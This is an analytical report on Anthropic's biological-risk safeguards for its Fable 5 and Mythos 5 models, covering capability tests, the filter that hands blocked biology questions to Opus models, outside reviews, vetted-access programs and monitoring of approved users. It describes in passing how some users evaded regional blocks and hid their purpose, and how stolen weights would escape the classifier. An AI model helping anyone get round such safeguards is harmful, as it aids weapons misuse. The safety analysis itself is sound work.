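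Mythos 5 handled misleading data better than the other models. The public AAV data came from a different type of the virus, so a system that relied too heavily on them would make bad predictions. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did worse with these data than without them, and Mythos Preview's scores also fell, but by less. Mythos 5's scores stayed about the same, which Anthropic sees as a sign of better scientific judgment.

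The result is directly useful for gene therapy because choosing better candidates means fewer failed experiments. But shell formation is only the first step. A developer also needs the shell to reach the right organ and enter the right cells, which the test doesn't measure.

The link to misuse is less direct. Someone trying to alter a dangerous virus would also benefit from knowing which changes leave its shell intact. But predicting whether a harmless virus's shell will form is far from making a virus more infectious or deadly. The result shows that Mythos 5 has one skill that such work would need, which medical researchers also need.

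### Why Anthropic blocked more than the thresholds required

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, but has never claimed to be certain that it has. It first took this precaution in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people who have basic science training in a weapons effort. It has applied the same reasoning to stronger models since.

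Anthropic gives two main reasons for deciding that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2. The model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, and it had poor strategic judgment, especially about how small errors add up over a long project. Anthropic also expects models to do worse in real research than on well-defined tests. It cites the crop-defense exercise, the virus-shell test and the views of the red teamers as evidence against its conclusion.

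Anthropic couldn't make the biological designs in a laboratory before launch, so it doesn't know whether they would work. Reviewers might have overrated or underrated them.

Anthropic added the wider filter because a model can be dangerous without replacing a world-class expert. CB-2 alone would not have required the filter. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up a well-funded expert team and materially improve its chance of developing a new biological weapon. It also thinks the model may already be able to replace leading experts in a few areas.

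The wide filter is close to what Anthropic had planned for a model that did cross CB-2. Its policy for such models calls for protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on a larger set of uses, covering the most likely routes to a new weapon. The verdict on whether Fable 5 crossed CB-2 therefore made less difference to its users than one might expect.

It could make more difference to security. For models past CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect its models well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse them, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard by itself. For Mythos 5, Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security and admitted that a determined, highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the model's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing its weights. A classifier on Fable 5 can't stop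 someone who runs their own copy of the model without it.

Overall, Anthropic estimated in June that the risk of catastrophe from new weapons was low, but higher than for any previous model. In August it rated the risks from both known and new weapons as low, though it was much less certain about new ones, according to a news story on Webull.

### Evidence about attackers

The tests show what a capable team might get from the model, but not whether such a team exists or wants to use Claude. On that point, Anthropic cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment. Anthropic quotes the Intelligence Community's warning that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats", in addition to its finding on state weapons programs.

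This is evidence that some groups have a motive, money and trained scientists, but not that Fable 5 would help them much. A state program may already employ the specialists that CB-2 treats as scarce, in which case Fable 5 would mainly help it work faster. The program might also hesitate to enter its plans into an American company's product, particularly one that keeps its traffic for 30 days.

Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they "could not find anywhere else". The June tests don't establish that, because the chemists without the model had only the internet and none of the exercises compared Mythos 5 with the best model from another company. The claim may be true, but testing it would require that comparison.

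Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) adds some evidence from actual misuse. It covers activity, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people involved used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case involved a Fable or Mythos model.

That is only mildly reassuring about Fable 5. The model was public for less than two months of that period before the August update, with nearly all its biology answers blocked, and the report covers only what Anthropic detected. The cases show that people misuse the less capable models too, so it matters how well Opus 5's own filters work.

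Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that contractors had used its models without the required biological safeguards running. The Next Web reported that the gap covered 133 million chats from May 2025 to April 2026, before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, as Webull reported, but it acknowledged that similar gaps could exist elsewhere.

### Opus 5 on the same tests

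The hand-off also depends on Opus 5 being less useful to an attacker than Fable 5. In August, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 doesn't have Fable 5's level of biological capability, but the difference is hard to see on the automated tests.

| Test | Result Anthropic treats as notable | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.802 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.872 |
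| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| DNA design test | 10 of 10 pathogens | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| RNA design | Above the 75th percentile of people | Passed | Passed, with a higher median |
| RNA prediction | Above the 75th percentile of people | Passed | Passed, with a higher median |
| Virus shells | Better than ESM-2 | Passed | Passed, with equal or better scores |

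Mythos 5 was clearly ahead only on the second virology task. It also did slightly better on most measures of the RNA task when both models could learn from earlier attempts.

The table may slightly overstate Opus 5's performance, because Anthropic tested several versions from different points in its training and reported the highest score on each test. For Mythos 5, it used an earlier helpful-only version on the first four tests and the final model on the others. The DNA design test is a poor guide to which model is more dangerous. Opus 4.8 did about as well on it as Opus 5, and Anthropic isn't confident that differences in the scores are meaningful in the real world.

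Even so, the virus-shell result is awkward for Anthropic. In June, it listed that test among its three strongest pieces of evidence that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2, mainly because the model handled misleading data so well. Six weeks later, Opus 5 scored higher on average than Mythos 5 with the same data. Anthropic found that both models recognized the problem in the data, but Opus 5 corrected for it more consistently.

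The other two pieces of evidence came from the crop-defense exercise and the red teaming. Anthropic ran neither of these on Opus 5, nor any uplift trials. It says human testing wasn't necessary because Opus 5 doesn't exceed Mythos 5's abilities. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because human testing is the best way to find out how the two models compare on long, open-ended work.

Anthropic instead relies mostly on the protein-design comparison described earlier, in which Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs and neither run of Opus 5 finished. Anthropic says it saw the same problem elsewhere, and that in several cases Opus 5 spent hours checking and debugging its own work and ran out of time.

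This weakness is plausible, and short tests with clear answers would miss it. But if both models were equally likely to succeed and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, it would be the Mythos 5 run a third of the time. It sounds like a patient user could reduce the excessive checking with better instructions, although Anthropic hasn't reported whether that works.

Opus 5 probably knows about as much biology as Mythos 5 and is about as good at short, well-defined tasks. Anthropic has some evidence that Opus 5 is worse at running a long research project by itself, but can't yet say how much worse.

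### What the hand-off still prevents

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 as well, so the hand-off does little to keep novices from getting help with known weapons. Both models have a narrow weapons filter to block such help.

The hand-off to Opus 5 is aimed at trained teams that present work toward a new weapon as ordinary research. Fable 5's wider filter should catch many of their requests, leaving them to continue with Opus 5.

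Like the chemist designing binders, the team would lose little from the switch on a short technical question but might lose a great deal on a project that runs for a day or more.

In July, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback model. The fallback model's score on the virology questions with images rose from 0.47 to 0.59, slightly above Mythos 5's. Honest biologists got better answers after a block, and so did anyone else whose questions got past Opus 5's filter.

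If better tests show no real gap between the models, either Fable 5's wide block achieves little and Anthropic could remove most of it, or Opus 5 is also too capable and needs a wide block too. The present arrangement makes sense only if Mythos 5 is meaningfully better at long research projects. Anthropic could check this fairly cheaply by repeating the protein-design comparison 20 or 30 times, using the released version of Opus 5 and harmless targets.

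### Outside reviews of the verdict

Outside reviewers have looked most closely at Mythos 5.1, the successor Anthropic released on 1 September. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post, the reviewers agree with Anthropic that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2, but they are much less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

They first object that it depends on the opinions of very few people. The evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons, so the verdict could depend on whom Anthropic happened to ask. This is a bigger problem for a finding that a model *can't* do something, because one expert who gets a new and workable idea out of the model shows that it can, while three who fail may just have asked in the wrong way. In June, Anthropic's own chemical testers found that Mythos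 5 struggled to produce new approaches "without specialized prompting", which suggests that the prompting matters.

The reviewers also think Anthropic may have given the model too little compute on the RNA task. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which the reviewers price at $50. They say a comparable scientist earns about $150 to $250 an hour, and they estimate that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At those rates, two to three hours of a scientist's time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the model's $50, which is a larger gap than the reviewers estimate.

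Cost is a rough measure of effort, because a model can do some kinds of analysis much faster than a person. But the underlying worry is reasonable. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5 did better on most measures when it had more time, twice as many tokens and earlier reports to learn from. Anthropic changed all three at once, so the test can't show how much the extra computing contributed. The reviewers suggest giving the model increasing amounts of computing power and publishing how its score changes.

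The reviewers' strongest criticism is that no independent group checked the verdict. Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other dangers, such as the risk of the model acting on its own, but disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. At a minimum, they want an outside group to see all the unpublished data behind the decision, ask questions and publish its conclusions. As an example, they cite a report by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, on a recent Anthropic Risk Report.

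Outsiders took part in the June tests of Mythos 5. Deloitte supplied red teamers, independent experts graded the exercises, and Dyno scored the RNA designs. But each saw only part of the evidence, and Anthropic alone assessed it as a whole. The August Risk Report had no independent review either. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested one but didn't.

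Simula, a Norwegian research organization, has also reviewed the June system card. But its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is about how transparent and checkable the document is, and Simula's researchers did not test the models.

*Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, from gentic.news, argues that Anthropic's threshold is set at the very end of the path to a weapon, which makes "not crossed" the likely verdict whenever the evidence is mixed. It is hard to prove that a model could replace a world-leading weapons expert, since nobody can responsibly run the full experiment. The article favors intermediate warning levels that would call for more caution earlier. Anthropic's wide block on Fable 5 resembled a response to such a warning, but the company chose it case by case. With a written intermediate level, outsiders would know in advance what evidence should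 lead to a wide block and what evidence would justify removing it.

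## Access for professional biologists and the safeguards on later models

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, but the filter still blocks most professional research and drug development. Biologists who do this work can fall back on Opus 5 or apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted scientists looser safeguards and access to Mythos, the version of the model that the public can't use.

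### From invitations to an application form

On launch day, Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it would soon offer Mythos 5 through "a broader trusted access program". Until then, biologists could get access only by invitation.

The export-control order then cut off even the invited users. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval, according to the past announcements listed on its current product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. When Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, access was still limited to a small set of vetted organizations.

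Anthropic opened the verification program more widely in September, as a beta. By then, labs without an invitation had waited at least twelve weeks since the June promise. By 9 November, organizations with "beneficial applications" in biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos through a form linked from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### What approval gives a team

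The program reportedly offers two kinds of grant:

- **Standard use** covers a team, which has to renew the grant every year.
- **High-risk use** covers a single project, which has to renew every six months. It removes the blocks on life-science requests.

Teams doing riskier work get fewer blocks because looser safeguards that still blocked their main subject would be of little use to them. A team that studies how viruses adapt to new hosts, for example, would trigger the filter constantly. Their access is also narrower and expires sooner, which gives Anthropic more chances to check what they are doing.

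Anthropic doesn't mention the two grants on its product pages for the 5.2 models. The *Claude Fable 5.2* page says only that teams whose "legitimate work is affected" can apply for "adjusted safeguards". Anthropic doesn't explain on either page what it checks, how long a decision takes or whether a rejected team can appeal.

The pages are also unclear about which models the program covers. They list four models on which security teams can apply for advanced cybersecurity capabilities, including the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but name only Mythos 5.2 for life scientists. A lab that wants looser biology safeguards on Opus 5.5 can't tell from these pages whether it can get them.

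Even a high-risk grant probably doesn't remove every protection. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Mythos 5.1 has its own safeguards, designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's ban on weapons work also applies to vetted users. The high-risk grant most likely lifts the blocks on dual-use research but leaves some protection against explicit requests for a weapon, though the product pages don't confirm this.

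Individual subscribers and people who use Claude through third-party platforms reportedly can't apply. A freelance scientist with a personal plan would therefore have to join a qualifying organization. A company that buys Claude through a cloud provider would apparently need to deal with Anthropic directly.

Mythos 5.2 costs the same as the public Fable 5.2, so price isn't what restricts access to it. Prices for both start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

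In a separate offer for academics, announced in late August in *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic made 10,000 free or discounted seats available. Applicants must be principal investigators (heads of research groups) or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution, and can then add the rest of their lab. Any researcher can also apply for up to $50,000 in usage credits per project. Seats and credits only lower the price of Claude. A lab's drug-design requests to Fable 5.1 will still go to an Opus model unless the lab also has looser safeguards.

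### How Anthropic monitors approved users

A team could pass the check and change its plans the next day. With yearly renewal, almost twelve months could pass before the next scheduled review, or almost six for a high-risk grant. Between reviews, Anthropic has to rely on monitoring.

To make this possible, Anthropic keeps 30 days of conversations on Mythos models by default, as it does on Fable.

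Storing conversations lets Anthropic detect patterns that a filter would miss. Someone who reads a month of conversations together may recognize the purpose behind 50 small lab questions, even if a classifier that checks one exchange at a time flags none of them.

Storing conversations is a drawback for drug companies, though, because their conversations may describe molecules they haven't yet patented. Some of Anthropic's customers have "zero data retention", under which Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations. Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated checks on data held in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible customers can keep zero retention on Fable 5.2. On Mythos 5.2, Anthropic offers this temporary exception only to members of the cybersecurity program who already have it.

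A drug developer with zero data retention can apparently keep it on Fable 5.2, but its most sensitive questions will go to a weaker model. To ask Mythos 5.2 those questions, the developer has to let Anthropic store them for a month.

### What is at stake: designing proteins

In August 2026, Anthropic published results in which Claude designed protein binders. The models it used weren't available to ordinary users for such work, because the public Fable 5 hands off requests for molecular design.

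Claude produced the proteins by running open-source programs that specialists already use, rather than inventing them from its own knowledge. Some of these programs propose new proteins, and others predict what shape a protein will take and how it will fit its target. Claude's contribution was to run them together at what Anthropic calls an expert level.

Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target, enough for roughly 2,500 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Anthropic admits that the vast majority of protein designers don't have that kind of budget.

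It then tried to reduce the cost. Mythos 5.1 made seven open-source biology programs up to 2.5 times as fast. An unreleased research model then worked on more than 30 programs for just under four weeks and made them about four times as fast on average. If the whole $10,000 had been spent running programs that sped up that much, the same work would now cost about $2,500.

Anthropic released all the faster code to the public. It also announced a design competition with Adaptyv Bio, a protein-testing company, offering up to $1 million in Claude credits and laboratory tests for more than 5,000 designs. Fable 5.1 would presumably still route unverified entrants' design requests to Opus, unless Anthropic makes an exception for the competition.

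The software is free to everyone, but the verification program controls access to a model that can run it well. For a large drug company, being blocked from the model is an inconvenience, because it can hire people to run the software instead. A three-person academic lab may have nobody who can. Attackers differ in the same way, since a well-funded team could hire skilled people while a small one might depend on the model. Anthropic's wide filter is aimed mainly at well-funded teams, which is awkward because they can most easily replace the model by hiring.

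### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic has released two more Fable models since the August update, and the boundary seems to have stayed where it was.

| Model | Release | Which biology it blocks | Who answers a blocked question |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Almost all biology, then mainly dual-use work from 6 August | Opus 4.8, then Opus 5 from 24 July |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Same safeguards as the updated Fable 5 | An Opus model |
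| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | No announced change | Opus 5 |

Fable 5.1 inherited the retrained classifier, and Anthropic presented the 85% cut again as one of the new model's improvements. The company had a commercial reason to publicize it. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

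Anthropic says that its "strong" cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone. The August update is the latest Fable announcement about biology safeguards listed on the product page. The biology filter could still have changed slightly since August. The page says that "many" biology queries go to Opus models, which would also be true of a somewhat wider or narrower filter.

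In July, Anthropic made Opus 5 the fallback model for blocked biology questions on the day it was released. Biology questions blocked on Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 5, even though Opus 5.5 was available by early October and Anthropic recommends it for most everyday work.

Anthropic doesn't explain this, but its test scores suggest a reason. On a 24-hour binder-design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, higher than the 79.1% scored by Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted users in September. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. Sending blocked design requests to Opus 5.5 would make little sense unless its own safeguards stopped them.

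The safeguards on Opus 5.5 may well restrict professional biology too. Anthropic reports most of the model's scores with safeguards on but gives the binder score without them, which suggests that the safeguards interfere with the task. The restrictions would then be spreading to Anthropic's second-best model, as one would expect if cheaper models keep catching up, and the verification program would matter to more people.

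Keeping Opus 5 as the fallback also means that users lose more from a block than they used to, because Fable gets better with each release while the model that answers the blocked questions has stayed the same since July. The wider gap between the two models is worse for honest biologists, but it makes the hand-off a better safeguard.

Researchers in other fields may hardly notice the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene, so the safeguards lowered Fable's score by less than one percentage point on this mix of tasks. Anthropic gives no score for Fable 5.2 on binder design, where the difference should be largest.

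### OpenAI's program

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar arrangement. As of July 2026, the company was offering "select institutions" a less restricted version of its services. It acknowledged that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for well-intentioned researchers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Who can get in | Vetted organizations, reportedly not individual subscribers | Select institutions that have a service agreement |
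| How to apply | Online form | Through an OpenAI account representative |
| What the company considers | Not listed on the product pages | Biosafety and security controls, intended use and other signs of good governance |
| What changes | Looser safeguards and access to Mythos | More detailed answers on dual-use topics |
| What stays off limits | Weapons work, though it is unclear which filters remain | Weapons work and other acute risks, which the filters still block |

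OpenAI is clearer about what stays blocked. It says its models still won't produce material associated with weapons, even for approved institutions. If Anthropic's high-risk grant does remove all life-science blocks, it permits more than OpenAI does and relies more on choosing the right people.

Anthropic's program looks easier to enter than OpenAI's, because a university lab can fill in a form, whereas a lab without an OpenAI contract has no account representative to ask. We can infer little from this about how many applicants either company accepts, which could easily matter more.

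### Why vet people at all

Retraining a classifier can't help it tell a vaccine lab from an attacker when both ask the same question about growing a virus. Checking who is asking adds information that the question doesn't contain.

Suppose 10,000 people ask that question and ten of them mean harm. A filter based only on the wording has to allow all of the requests or none. Vetting the users might approve 8,000 of the honest ones and one of the ten. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how vetting can help thousands of scientists without helping every attacker. The safety of this approach depends almost entirely on how many of the ten it rejects.

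Anthropic makes a related argument about cybersecurity in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), pointing out that finding and fixing a software flaw takes the same skills as exploiting it. The company therefore blocks most cybersecurity work on its public models and gives defenders separate access to its best ones, at three levels.

The argument is somewhat weaker in biology. A company that finds a flaw in its software can often fix it within days, so giving defenders a head start may remove the danger altogether. A vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute, and may not exist when someone releases a new pathogen. Defenders in biology still need good tools, but a head start of a few months protects them less, and one wrongly approved attacker could do more damage.

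Vetting also makes a wide filter easier to defend. If the scientists who most need access can get it, Anthropic can keep blocking dual-use requests from everyone else with less harm to medicine. This works only if most of those scientists can get approval.

### Scientists who can't get in, or can't wait

Many professional biologists may not get access through the program. Independent researchers, students without a supportive lab, and scientists at small companies with little track record to show are the most likely to be left out. Researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services can't legitimately use Claude at all. Well-known institutions should find it easiest to prove they are trustworthy, and many of them already have the most staff and money.

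Anthropic could fairly reply that, for short questions, the August update made exclusion a much smaller problem and Opus 5 should still help with most of what Fable 5 hands off. But that doesn't help a small lab that wants the model to run a protein-design project for a day, the kind of work where the stronger model seemed to have its biggest advantage.

Delay is a separate problem. A lab starting work on a new outbreak needs help that week, and project-by-project grants are badly suited to work nobody could have planned. Yearly team grants should partly solve this, because a lab that already has one can start at once. But if the outbreak work counts as high-risk, the lab would presumably need a new grant. A fast way to approve grants during public-health emergencies would be an obvious addition.

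### A gatekeeper with its own drug programs

Anthropic currently decides which research is "legitimate" or "beneficial", and it has a stake in those decisions. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes research partnerships with six organizations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb and the investment firm The Column Group. Anthropic has also begun its own drug discovery, including programs for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

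A small biotechnology company that works on the same diseases would have to apply to Anthropic, a possible competitor, for access to Anthropic's best model. It would probably have to explain its project and let Anthropic store its conversations for 30 days. Anthropic may handle all of this fairly, but the company would have no good way to check.

The best reply is that Anthropic makes money from the customers it approves, so it has little reason to turn away honest ones. The scientists who do its own drug work also know what normal research looks like, which should help it recognize legitimate applications. But the same financial incentive could lead it to approve people the program is meant to keep out.

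The government could do the vetting instead. It has access to intelligence that Anthropic lacks, and it has no commercial interest in drugs. But it can be clumsy. Its June order barred every foreign national from using the models. A simpler improvement would be for Anthropic to publish how many teams apply, how many it accepts and how long they wait, and to let an outside panel hear appeals.

### When the scientist is the threat

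Vetting is based on the assumption that a real scientist at a real institution is probably safe. Nearly all of them are, but the exceptions can do terrible harm. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, who would have looked like an excellent applicant for access.

Anthropic's September misuse report raises the same worry. The people in its five biological case studies were "working scientists", according to McPhillips (2026) in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. One wanted help with a grant application for research on how the chikungunya virus spreads and escapes immunity. Another was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Other cases involved venom toxins and the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

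Anthropic counted about 35 research efforts that might be concerning over 30 days of activity. It couldn't tell whether any of the people behind them meant harm. A secret weapons program is unlikely to appear in a grant application, and some of these scientists may have been doing the ordinary, if controversial, research they appeared to be doing.

The case studies also offer some support for vetting. The users had evaded regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work. A program that confirms where applicants work and what they are working on would make both harder. Anthropic found these users by examining what they did with its models, and it can examine approved users' activity in the same way.

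But if Anthropic couldn't judge these scientists' intentions from their conversations, it is unlikely to do much better with an application form. The attackers Anthropic worries about most are well-funded expert teams, possibly backed by a government. Such a team could supply a real institute, real publications and a plausible medical project. Vetting should therefore work worst against the groups that led Anthropic to add the wide filter. It should work well against lone amateurs, but the narrower weapons filters already target them.

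This makes monitoring after approval at least as important as the check before it, especially for projects with a high-risk grant. But without the program, Anthropic would have to either block professional biologists indefinitely or open Mythos's biology capabilities to everyone, which would be much more dangerous than approving a few thousand known scientists.
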